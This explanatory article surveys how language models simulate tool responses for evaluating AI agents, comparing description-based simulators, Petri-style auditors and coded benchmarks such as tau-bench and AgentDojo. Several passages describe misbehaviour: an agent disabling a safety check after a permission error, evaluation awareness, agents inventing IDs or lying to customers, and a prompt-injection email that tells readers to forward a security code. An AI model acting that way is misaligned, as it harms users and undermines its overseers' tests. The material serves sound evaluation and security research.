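# Using a language model to simulate tool responses when evaluating AI agents

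## Why an agent's behaviour depends on state outside the conversation

In tool simulation, one language model, the tool simulator, reads another model's tool calls and writes the responses that the real tools would have returned. Developers and outside evaluators use it to test AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A tool might run a command in a terminal, search a mailbox or book a meeting. Real software answers these calls in ordinary use, but it is often unavailable in a test because the evaluator has no copy of the user's files or accounts, and connecting an unreleased model to the real ones could do damage.

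Researchers disagree about how to produce tool responses when evaluating AI agents. Some give a simulator only a description of the tools, some give it records of real use, and others prefer to build and run real software. They disagree largely about how much of a tool's response a model can work out from the conversation, which depends on what determines the response.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. A program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, sends it a system prompt, a list of tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the tool response to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic of the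 company's command-line coding agent.

The model has no direct access to files or servers. It learns about them only through text, which depends on external state: the files, databases, accounts and network services outside the conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by the OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on this state or change it.

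Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark that tests language models as simulators, write one turn of the loop as two functions. If the environment is in state s and the agent makes call a, then

o = O(s, a; ξ) and s′ = T(s, a; ξ)

Here o is the response, s′ is the new state, and ξ stands for inputs that arise at run time and need not be in the stored state, such as a clock reading.

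The agent receives o but never sees s or s′. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, therefore treats the setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for acting on incomplete observations. The agent chooses each call based on the history h, which consists of all earlier calls and responses. Changing one response changes the history from then on, so any later call may also change.

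Some tool calls change the state while returning almost nothing. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of deleting the file report.txt. The terminal prints nothing informative, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail.

### What the simulator has to guess

A tool simulator replaces O and T but has no access to the state s. In the simplest arrangement, it receives a description of the environment, the history h and the new call a, and must predict the response o from them.

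The difficulty is that many states fit the same history. If a conversation has shown three files from a repository of two thousand, the other files could contain almost anything. Consider an ideal simulator, one that knew every tool's rules and never made a mistake in reasoning. It could do no better than weigh up the possible states:

P(o | h, a) = Σ P(s | h) · P(o | s, a), summing over all states s

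If the tool is deterministic and the history determines everything the call depends on, only one response is possible, and the ideal simulator always gives it. But when many responses are consistent with the history, even the ideal simulator has to pick one, and it will often pick the wrong one.

A simulator can fail for two reasons. It may lack information about the state, such as the contents of a file that its context doesn't provide. Or it may have the relevant state in its context but still produce the wrong result, because it misapplies the tool's rules, invents a rule or loses track of an earlier change. A better model or a copy of the tool's source code can reduce these errors of computation, but neither will supply the missing information about the state.

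Experiments can separate errors caused by missing state from errors of computation. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of workplace and social media tools. They checked 14 of them, from the office suite Lark, against 50 real interactions, half of which had succeeded on the real server and half of which had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers reconstructed the state from which the real call had started and loaded it into the simulator, so that an error caused by a missing user ID would not be mistaken for bad logic. Even so, a baseline that worked from the tools' documentation alone rejected 13 of the 25 calls that the real server had accepted. The researchers attribute this to constraints that the baseline had made up. Those are errors of computation, though the documentation is partly responsible if it left out how the server really behaves.

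Liu and colleagues use a similar control. They give the model the tool's code and the full state as it was before the call, then ask for the response and a list of changes to the state. Any mistake the model still makes, except in values such as clock readings, is a computation error.

### One file, five ways to answer

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program parses dates. The agent runs the tests, sees one failure and edits a file called dates.py. Months later, an evaluator wants to know how a newer, unreleased model (the candidate model) would have handled the same request. The evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including the user's message (the prefix) and has the candidate model continue from there. Researchers call this resampling, and OpenAI's deployment simulation applies it to large samples of past conversations to forecast misbehaviour before a release.

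The candidate takes different steps from the original agent. It first creates a file, repro.py, with four lines of code that trigger the bug. Several calls later, it reads the file back. The evaluator could answer that read call in any of five ways.

| Source of the response | What the candidate gets when it reads repro.py | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded responses | Nothing, since no recorded call matches | Works only while the candidate repeats the original agent's steps |
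| Fixed stub | The same canned text as for every call, which is wrong here | Cheap, but ignores the state entirely |
| Live system | The four lines | The file now sits in the user's real repository |
| Rebuilt container | The four lines | Later calls go wrong unless someone saved every file they need |
| Tool simulator | The four lines, if the simulator keeps track of the write | Nothing enforces this |

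A less obvious flaw of replay is that it can return a stale response even when the recording contains the exact call. Suppose the candidate edits dates.py and then runs the tests. The recording contains a response to that command, which reports one failure, but the original agent ran the tests before its edit. Replay matches only on the call a, while the correct response also depends on the state s.

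An evaluator who has only recordings can still score single steps. Li and colleagues describe offline benchmarks of this kind, such as Mind2Web, which takes saved snapshots of websites and compares the model's next action with the one a human annotator took. On such a test, the candidate's decision to write repro.py would not match the annotator's action, and the evaluator would not find out whether the candidate went on to fix the bug.

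The live system gives the right answer, but using it can cause real harm. A stray repro.py does little damage, but the same access would let the candidate delete a database or send confidential details to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues point out that these are the harms the evaluation is meant to forecast. The live system has also changed since the recording, and somebody may have fixed the bug by now.

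A container is an isolated environment with its own files and software. The candidate can easily read repro.py back there, because the disk holds whatever the candidate wrote, but running the file can fail. If dates.py loads a settings file that the user never committed to version control, a container built only from the committed code will lack that file, and the candidate will see an error that would not have occurred on the user's machine. Williams and colleagues therefore check out the code as it stood at the time and include the untracked files.

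The simulator has the information it needs to simulate reading repro.py, because the call that created the file included its four lines in the arguments. If the simulator answers that the file doesn't exist, it has made a computation error. But the output of running repro.py also depends on dates.py. If the conversation hasn't shown dates.py, the simulator has to make up the output.

Some designs keep a separate record of the state to try to prevent the simulator from forgetting earlier writes. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator that lets an agent try out tool calls and refine them, bases each response partly on a compact summary of what earlier calls did. Long and colleagues also separate what is true in the current run from what old recordings show about the environment in general. For example, a recording of someone reading a file shows how a terminal prints files, but not that the same file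 exists in the current run. If their simulator's state has no entry for a file, the simulator has to treat the file's existence as unknown rather than assume the file is absent.

### Sources of dependence

Files are probably the easiest kind of external state to save, but some tool calls depend on many files at once. For example, a search for every file that mentions a given function depends on the whole repository, so a simulator that has seen three files can answer correctly only by luck.

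State is harder to obtain for connectors than for files. A connector is a tool that links the agent to an outside service such as email, chat or a document store, and what it returns depends on whose account it is. Wang and colleagues observe that a realistic set-up typically requires access to private user data, and that privacy and security concerns restrict how far anyone can collect or share it. Even an evaluator who remembers to save the state of the files may therefore have no right to the data behind a connector.

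Network services change whether or not the agent does anything. Li and colleagues note that constant updates and pop-up windows make live websites hard to predict, even for an agent that repeats the same action. Two identical calls an hour apart can return different responses, and both can be correct. A saved copy of the service captures only one moment, so it doesn't reproduce these changes.

An agent's behaviour also depends on transient failures, such as a request that times out or a service that goes down for a minute and recovers. A snapshot of the files will not reproduce these failures, and often the only trace of one is the error message in the original run. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. A simulator whose tools always work would therefore leave out some of the situations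 that matter most in a safety evaluation.

Finally, a response can depend on earlier tool results, including ones that the simulator invented. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to schedule a meeting hosted by a colleague named Zhao. The calendar tool requires Zhao's internal user ID, which the agent has to get by passing her phone number to a lookup tool. A simulator could make up this ID without much harm, provided that its calendar tool then accepts that ID and rejects others. Weaker models often skip the lookup and supply the phone number or an invented ID. If the simulator scheduled the meeting anyway, the agent's mistake would look like a success.

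### Fidelity, consistency and plausibility

Zhao's invented ID is false but may still be perfectly adequate for the test, which suggests that a simulated response can be judged by more than one standard.

Fidelity is a stricter standard than internal consistency or plausibility. A simulated environment has fidelity to the extent that its responses and changes of state match those of the real one. Li and colleagues distinguish this from merely working, because a task can run without trouble in a simulator whose behaviour has drifted from the real system's. Internal consistency requires only that the simulator's responses agree with one another. Plausibility is the weakest standard, requiring only that a response look like something the tool might return.

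A simulated tool response can be plausible and consistent without being faithful. Suppose the candidate tries to read dates.py, and the simulator, which was never given the file, writes eighty lines of sensible Python. The response is plausible, and if the simulator returns the same eighty lines on the next read, it is also consistent. But the real dates.py has different functions and a different bug, so the response has no fidelity, and the candidate may then spend the rest of the run repairing code that never existed. Fidelity can also require inconsistency, because if a colleague edits the real file between two reads, a faithful simulator has to return two different texts.

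Researchers sometimes instruct simulators to produce plausible results rather than faithful ones. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the simulator to reuse results from a reference conversation if it contains related ones, and otherwise to generate "reasonable results" from the query. This may be good enough for training an agent on varied material, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what a model will do in one company's codebase.

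The three standards also require different evidence. A reader who knows the tool can judge plausibility from one response and consistency from the full transcript. Judging fidelity requires the real response, which the evaluator using a simulator lacks, so researchers have to measure it where they can still run the real tools or have saved their output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a judge model the simulated and real responses side by side and has it rate several qualities separately, including format and coherence with the earlier context and tool state. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) reports average judge-model scores of 4.72 out of 5 for internal consistency and 4.36 for overall fidelity, over 100 runs in a simulated environment. If the judge cannot compare each response with a real one, its fidelity score is closer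 to a plausibility score.

A simulator can return the right confirmation message while recording the wrong update, so Liu and colleagues score the response and the change of state separately. The agent cannot notice the error until a later call depends on that update.

An implausible response creates a different problem, because the candidate may recognise the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states its suspicion. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. A repro.py that vanishes a minute after the candidate wrote it could reveal the test. The eighty invented lines of dates.py probably wouldn't, because they look plausible, so an evaluator reading the transcript could easily miss them too.

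## The case for simulating tools from a description alone

Many evaluations test how a model behaves in a type of situation, so they do not need the contents of a particular user's disk. The evaluator can give a simulator the tools' definitions and a short scenario, and let it make up everything else. For example, almost any buggy file will serve to test whether a model admits that its fix has failed, so the eighty invented lines of dates.py would do little harm there. They would ruin a forecast of how the model will behave in one company's codebase.

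The idea dates back to at least 2023, when Ruan and colleagues built a sandbox in which a language model emulated the tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the sandbox among earlier evaluation work that faced the cost and scarcity of real tools.

### What a description saves

Building working software for an agent to use takes a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites the figures for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate coded versions of everyday apps. AppWorld's developers wrote about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months. A tool definition for a simulator takes a few lines, which give the tool's name, its parameters and their types, and a sentence on what it does.

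A team can therefore test tools that don't exist yet. For example, it can check whether an agent can handle a planned refund tool before anyone has programmed it. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal add that the simulated tool can inform how the real one should behave.

Simulated calls also avoid the damage that live tools could do. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, which introduces a simulator for the Strands agent toolkit, stresses this benefit. Safety evaluators need it more than ordinary testers because their tests have to let an agent carry out harmful actions.

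For safety work, though, the largest benefit is probably that evaluators can choose the situation an agent faces. Records of ordinary use will contain very few cases in which an agent discovers that somebody is about to change its instructions for the worse, but an evaluator can describe such a case in a sentence. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, comes with a sample test in which an agent advising a wealth management firm finds files about an update due the next day. Under the update, the agent is to favour high-risk investments for all clients because they bring in more fees.

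Variations on a simulated test take as little work as the original. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes tests in which a model working inside a fictional organisation finds evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This result suggests that the models were reacting partly to the structure of the story. The researchers would have had to build a second set of company files to run this control in a coded environment.

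### From tool call to simulated response

Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* documentation illustrates such a simulator, ToolSimulator, using two tools: a heating control and a room sensor. The evaluator describes the starting state in one line: 68°F, humidity 45%, heating and cooling off. The agent might then set the heating to 72°F.

1. **Interception.** A wrapper stands in for the real function and catches the call. The function's own code never runs and can be empty.
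2. **Argument check.** The wrapper compares the agent's arguments with the tool's schema, which specifies the parameters and their types.
3. **Prompt.** The wrapper assembles a prompt from the input schema, the output schema, the agent's arguments, the starting description and a list of earlier calls with their responses.
4. **Generation.** A language model reads the prompt and writes a response.
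5. **Format check.** Code compares the response with the output schema. For the heating control, the response needs a number for the temperature and one of four permitted modes. A malformed response never reaches the agent.
6. **Record and return.** The wrapper stores the tool's name, the arguments, the response and the time, and the agent receives the response as if the tool had run.

The agent next reads the room sensor. Unless the evaluator has linked the two tools, the simulator will generate the reading without the heating call in its prompt. The evaluator can link them by giving them a shared label, and each tool's prompt then includes the calls made to both.

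Even then, the simulator has to guess the sensor's reading. It might return 72°F, as if the room had warmed up instantly, or 69°F, as if a few minutes had passed. Both pass the format check because they are numbers, but 30°F would pass too. The check catches responses that the agent's software can't parse, but it doesn't test whether the value is right.

ToolSimulator's "state" is a history made up of the starting description and the list of past calls. No program computes the current temperature from them. In the notation used earlier, the simulator has h and a sketch of the initial s, and the model has to reapply T, the function that updates the state, each time it answers.

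ToolSimulator also limits the history, by default to the last 20 calls for each group of linked tools. If a coding agent creates repro.py on its first call and reads it back on its 22nd, the write has dropped out of the prompt, and the simulator has to guess the four lines the agent wrote. The starting description stays in every prompt, so once the call that turned the heating on has dropped out, the prompt will contain only the original statement that the heating is off. Evaluators can raise the limit, and would have to for runs of hundreds of calls.

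A more detailed starting description makes the responses more realistic, and Strands Agents suggests a way to add detail without exposing private data. The evaluator computes summary statistics for a real table, such as a company's sales records, and pastes them into the description. The simulated sales figures then fall in a believable range, but they may not match the real ones, because the average and spread of a company's sales don't determine what it sold in one region in one quarter.

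Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a similar simulator, still experimental, that relies less on the model. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, it first looks for a fixed response that the evaluator has prepared, and a model writes the response only if no fixed one applies. The evaluator can make a payment tool always decline, or make an inventory service fail on 20% of calls, with a fixed random seed so that the same failures recur in every run. This is a simple way to add the transient failures that simulators tend to leave out.

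ADK's simulator also has a model read all the tool definitions in advance and identify which tools depend on each other. If one tool creates an order and another looks orders up, the simulator stores each order number it invents and returns a "not found" error for any other number. That would catch an agent that makes up an ID, like the agents that skipped the lookup for Zhao's user ID. The simulator could also wrongly reject an order that a customer placed before the run, unless the evaluator had supplied a database snapshot.

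Evaluators should know about one default. If they leave a tool out of the configuration, ADK runs the real one.

### An auditor that writes the whole scene

Petri goes further than either toolkit, because a single model, the auditor, writes everything the target model sees. A researcher gives the auditor a seed instruction, a few sentences describing the scenario and the behaviour to look for. According to Anthropic, the auditor can set the system prompt, create tools, send messages as the user, write the result of each tool call, roll the conversation back, and end it. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

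Petri's initial release ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more instructions. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

ToolSimulator's model answers a call from the schema and the history, whatever the evaluator hopes to learn. Petri's auditor also writes tool responses, but does so to bring out a particular behaviour in the target. If the target opens a folder that nobody planned for, the auditor can fill it with something relevant. However, its responses depend partly on the researcher's hypothesis, which is never true of real software.

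Rollback makes the auditor better at searching. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach, and the target has no memory of the first attempt. Early versions rarely did this and instead repeated the request or applied more pressure. That mostly led to further refusals, so Anthropic rewrote the auditor's prompt to encourage earlier rollbacks.

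Rollback also makes the results hard to read as rates. If a target misbehaves in one attempt out of ten, an auditor who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a user who asks once has a 10% chance. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removes the rollback tools for its measurements, mainly so that the researchers don't have to choose which branch to score.

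*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that researchers first used Petri to find scenarios that elicit harmful behaviour, and have since extended it for use in a tool that measures how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic cautions that the scores from Petri's judge are rarely useful in absolute terms. A model's average score for deception covers many scenarios that give it no occasion to deceive, so the average depends on the mix of seeds. Comparisons between models that faced the same seeds are more informative.

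Unrealistic tools have been a recurring problem. Early auditors created tools with names like process_financial_data and gave no indication of how anyone might have built them. Anthropic steered the auditor towards familiar tools such as web search, command lines and email, but conceded that "tool realism remains imperfect". The seeds were partly to blame. When Anthropic revised them for the second version, it found that vague instructions led the auditor to fill the gaps with unrealistic details. Adding concrete background often fixed this, so some of the effort saved on programming goes into writing a better description.

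### Inferring a state that the evaluator can score

Running software gives the evaluator a database to inspect at the end, which neither a list of past calls nor a judge's impression of a transcript provides. Coded benchmarks such as τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, compare the final database with the one that a correct run would leave, so an agent can get credit for any route to the goal. Chuang and colleagues try to keep this kind of scoring without the database, using a method they call Proxy State-Based Evaluation.

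Each test begins with a written scenario containing the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial contents of the imaginary database (the system facts), the expected final state, and the agent's expected behaviour. For example, if the user wants to add $100 to a balance and the system facts include a valid source of funds, the balance is $100 higher in the expected final state.

One model plays the user and others play the tools. A further model, the state tracker, writes out a structured guess at the database after every tool call. At step k, with request q, the two central operations are

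r_k = f_tool(s₀, s̃_{k−1}, q_k) and s̃_k = f_state(τ_{≤k})

A tracker infers each new system state from the full transcript rather than from its own previous guess, to stop an early mistake from carrying forward. The tool simulator reads this inferred state, called the proxy state, before it answers, so a payment made at step 3 should appear in the balance at step 4. When the run ends, a judge compares the final proxy state and the transcript with what the scenario expects. It decides whether the agent succeeded and attributes any failure to the agent or to the simulated user.

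Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and account management, kept 51 for testing and ran each of those ten times. A separate judge found that the tool simulator hallucinated in 1.33% of test runs. Replacing the state tracker with a weaker model, GPT-4o, raised this rate to 3.61%. The rate also rose steadily as more system facts were randomly deleted from the scenarios. Anthropic similarly found, when it revised Petri's seeds, that a simulator makes up less when it has a more detailed description.

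The 1.33% figure measures consistency with the scenario, not accuracy against real software. The researchers count a hallucination when a response contains information that neither the system facts nor the agent's request supports, so a response can pass this test and still differ from what PayPal's servers would return. A related weakness is that the tracker records a payment if the simulated tool reports success, so a simulator that wrongly accepts a bad request will produce a final state that looks correct.

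Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with human experts more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on the benchmark's main score, which is whether the agent completed the goal. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and the researchers calculated how often both experts and the judge gave the same label. All three agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the tool simulator had hallucinated, 94.7% on whether the simulated user had, and 82.7% on whether the agent had completed the goal, for an average of 90.7%. Some of the disagreement may have been between the two experts, since this measure counts that too. In a separate check of 50 intermediate states, the tracker was right 92% of the time.

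Chuang and colleagues scored five agents under three combinations of simulator and judge. The most useful result for evaluators is that the agents ranked in the same order each time, although their scores changed. With GPT-5 as the simulator and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5 scored 75.78% as an agent, compared with 85.76% in the default combination, and Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, fell from 65.64% to 53.75%. With Gemini as both simulator and judge, they scored 86.59% and 64.59%, close to their default scores. A developer could use this benchmark to choose between two agents, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an agent completes at least 80% of its tasks.

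### Agents that learned from invented responses

All the figures so far come from inside a simulation. Researchers who train agents on simulated responses can test those agents outside the simulation, so their results offer independent evidence that the responses are good enough to train on.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* presents Simia, a system with two parts. In the first, a language model writes entire runs, including the user's messages, the agent's calls and the tool responses, and the researchers fine-tune a smaller model on them. They generated 90,000 runs this way from about 5,000 example runs of airline and retail tasks. In the second, the agent in training makes its own calls, while OpenAI's o4-mini writes each response and decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. Simia's simulator gets one example run in its prompt in addition to a description.

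Tang and colleagues simulate tools on a public marketplace from their names and parameters, without executing any of them. Their simulator, Qwen3-8B, also generates the tasks, simulates the user, and scores the results. It is small enough for a research group to run on its own hardware.

They also defend the approach in principle. Suppose an agent looks up the weather in Seattle and the simulator returns light rain and 52°F. They argue that the accuracy of this report matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, reads the returned fields and gives a consistent answer, all of which an agent can learn to do even from a false report.

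The results largely support them. The benchmarks in the table run on code or compare calls with known answers, so the simulators did not produce the tool responses or the scores.

| Agent before training | Simulator | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 and o4-mini (Simia) | τ²-Bench, airline and retail | 36.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 and o4-mini (Simia) | OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 |
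| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B (Tang and colleagues) | Berkeley function calling, single-turn | 8.38 | 83.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B (Tang and colleagues) | Berkeley function calling, multi-turn | 0.00 | 7.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B (Tang and colleagues) | Berkeley function calling, multi-turn | 39.88 | 46.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B (Tang and colleagues) | τ²-Bench, retail | 42.98 | 45.61 |

Simia's 32-billion-parameter agent scored higher than GPT-4o, which scored 54.2 on the same tasks. Qwen3-8B improved by practising against tools it simulated itself, although a judge model rated those simulated tools 3.77 out of 5, the lowest score for any part of the simulation.

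Some of the gains Tang and colleagues report could be chance. For models that already had tool training, many of the confidence intervals overlap. On the retail tasks, for example, Qwen3-8B's interval runs from 34.3 to 52.2 before training and from 36.8 to 54.8 after. A much larger simulator, with 397 billion parameters, produced a worse agent in most comparisons. The researchers suspect this has to do with the compressed version they ran.

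Gains can also be narrow. Tang and colleagues tested an agent released by the Simia team, which had trained it on airline and retail tasks. It beat the original Qwen3-8B 38 to 24 on τ²-Bench's airline tasks but scored 2.00 on multi-turn function calling, where the original scored 39.88. Tang and colleagues don't establish why. Simia's developers warn that simulation may introduce biases that differ from real deployments, but heavy training on a few domains could also have caused the drop.

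### Why success in training doesn't settle the matter

The weather argument carries over to some evaluations. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent passes the right city to a weather tool, a false temperature does no harm. It matters when the agent's next decision depends on it. For example, when a user has asked the agent to cancel an outdoor event if there is frost, the invented temperature determines whether the evaluator sees the agent cancel it.

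Training can tolerate errors in simulated tool responses better than evaluation can. An agent that practises on thousands of runs only needs the responses to reward good habits more often than bad ones, and its developers can check the outcome afterwards on working software. An evaluation is itself the check, so a systematic error in the responses biases the result. Suppose a coding agent hits a permission error in 10% of real runs and, in half of those, disables a safety check to get past it, for a true rate of 5%. A simulator that grants every permission will give an estimate near zero, and adding more runs will make that estimate look more precise without correcting it.

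Some simulator features that help in training are faults in a test. Simia fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, then trained it further on office tasks, once with the real software and once with the simulator. The agent trained with the simulator scored higher, with 64.7 against 60.8 on tasks that involve two applications and 34.5 against 28.6 on tasks that involve three. Simia suggests that the simulator's error messages were more helpful. When an action failed, the real software returned a short fixed message, while the simulator explained the problem, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. An agent learns faster from such hints, but an evaluator who used the same simulator would be giving agents help that the real software doesn't give, and would probably overestimate how well they cope without it.

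Tang and colleagues' tool simulator raises a similar concern because its prompt includes the user's ultimate goal, information that real tools don't have. A simulated search tool given this goal may return the one relevant result at the top of the list, and an agent that never checks its results would then look as reliable as one that does.

To show that a simulator is good enough for evaluation, researchers would have to run the same agent with simulated tools and with real ones, then compare its behaviour. The training results don't include this comparison. Both papers score their finished agents on outside benchmarks, so they don't show how close a score from the simulator would have been to the benchmark score. Even Strands Agents advises developers to add live tests for the parts of a product that matter most.

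## The case for running real software

ToolSimulator's room sensor could report 72°F or 69°F because nothing in the test stored the room's temperature. A programmer could fix this with one variable for the temperature and a rule for how fast the room warms. The test would then be a small executable environment, one where program code stores the state and computes the tool responses.

The programmer's rule might not match how real rooms behave. But the agent would get the same reading every time it took the same steps, and a setting made on the first call would still be in effect on the 22nd. When the run ended, the evaluator could look up the final setting instead of having a model infer it from the transcript. These are the main reasons to use executable environments.

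### State that persists

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in two imaginary businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop's database has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read or change a database only through tools, which are Python functions. In the notation used earlier, this code implements both T and O. It is deterministic, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result.

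A real tool works on the full database however long the conversation gets, and it can enforce rules. For example, if the agent enters a payment ID that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error, so the agent can't use an invented ID.

Repeatable tools also let Yao and colleagues measure how reliable an agent is. They run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate the chance that k attempts would all succeed:

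pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, its pass^1 is 0.75, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

The tools followed the same rules in all of those runs, so the inconsistency came from GPT-4o and the language model that played the customer. Simulated tools would have added another possible source, and an evaluator would have had trouble telling an erratic agent from one that received inconsistent tool responses.

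### Scoring the final database

One of τ-bench's customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her instructions, which the agent can't see, are to choose whichever saves more money if she can't do both, and to ask for both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.

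At the end of the run, a program compares the database with the one that a correct run would leave, in which the only change is the return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The final score is the product of the two checks, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The agent can look up orders in any sequence and word its questions in any way. The test compares the final database with the expected one, without using a model to judge the transcript. The agent fails if the two differ, for example because it exchanged an item it shouldn't have or refunded the wrong card.

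AppWorld applies the same idea to imitations of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses it to test small models, a typical task takes the agent about 50 lines of code and about ten calls. AppWorld then checks the final database against assertions that its developers wrote by hand. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which compares several such benchmarks, notes that these tests also look for unintended changes. An agent that pays the right friend but also deletes an unrelated email can therefore fail, whereas a judge model reading a long transcript could easily miss the deletion.

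State checks miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the database. τ-bench's rules require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it returns an item, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and still get full marks. Lies are a bigger problem, because if an agent invents a reason for refusing a refund, the database looks the same as if it had told the truth. An evaluator who wants to measure deception still needs a person or a model to read the conversation, even when every tool is real software.

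### What such environments cost

Comparing the final database with a single goal state is fair only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, and ensuring that takes a lot of work. Yao and colleagues designed the databases, tools and rules by hand, then had GPT-4 write code to generate the entries. For each task, they wrote the customer's instructions, ran an agent, looked for ambiguities and revised. If the instructions didn't say which card the customer preferred, for example, the simulated customer might name a different one in each run, and a competent agent would sometimes fail. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

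Developers also have to test the environment itself. *ProST* reports that AppWorld's unit tests cover 98% of its engine's code. For UI-TAU Bench, a later benchmark with ten domains, annotators checked every tool. According to *When Interfaces Speak*, the developers kept a tool only if two annotators agreed that it was correct, judging by the domain's rules and how the tool changed the database.

Developers simplify their environments to reduce the work of building them. Yao and colleagues chose the simplest databases and rules they could, since complicated ones are hard to keep consistent. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting airline and retail tools may differ substantially from real systems. A τ-bench score, though precise, may therefore not reflect how an agent would perform with a real airline's systems. Li and colleagues add that hand-built environments tend to cover a narrow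 range of situations.

Implementing a simulated tool in code keeps its responses consistent with each other but doesn't guarantee that they match the real tool's. The surest way to make them match is to run the same software that users run. This is easy enough for a terminal or a compiler but usually impossible for an airline's booking system.

### Tool responses that contain an attack

Security researchers have another reason to prefer code. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses coded imitations of an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank to test how well agents resist such attacks.

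Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a simulator like ToolEmu, Ruan and colleagues' 2023 sandbox, in which a language model also scores the run. They argue that a prompt injection might fool the simulator as well as the agent, and that a particularly successful one might also hijack the scoring model.

Suppose an attacker's email tells whoever reads it to forward a security code to an outside address. When the agent opens the inbox, the simulator has to write a response that includes the email. If the simulator's prompt contains earlier responses, as ToolSimulator's does, the email will also be in the prompt on later calls. A simulator that obeyed the email might report that the code had been sent when the agent had not sent it, and the evaluator would record a successful attack. A simulator trained to distrust such text might instead leave the email out or tone it down, which would make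 the agent look more robust than it is. A Python function avoids both errors because it copies the email into the response without interpreting it.

AgentDojo's emails and files contain placeholders where the evaluator inserts the attack. After the run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and a second checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, such as getting a certain email sent. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

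*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that, as a control, AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to see whether the agent could achieve it at all. Without this control, evaluators could mistake an incompetent agent for a secure one. The concern is realistic, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when the injection works.

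Debenedetti and colleagues infer the risk of simulators being hijacked from how the attacks work, and they don't measure how often it happens. Even a low rate would matter when the attack success rate being measured is close to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports a test with 129 browser environments, each with a program that checks whether the injection succeeded. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded. Anthropic's existing safeguards reduced this to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero. That zero is easier to trust if the scorer was a program than if it was a model that had just read the attack.

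### Code that imitates personal apps

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MCP-Persona, takes a middle course. It uses language models to build the tools but not to run them.

The researchers first connected the real services, such as Lark, Slack and Instagram, to test accounts. Annotators wrote valid calls for each tool and recorded the responses. A language model then made these calls invalid by giving a parameter the wrong type, leaving out a required field, exceeding a permitted range or combining contradictory values. The researchers ran the altered calls on the live services too, because the documentation often omits constraints and gives little detail about what errors look like. Finally, a language model used the collected calls and responses to write a Python program for each tool.

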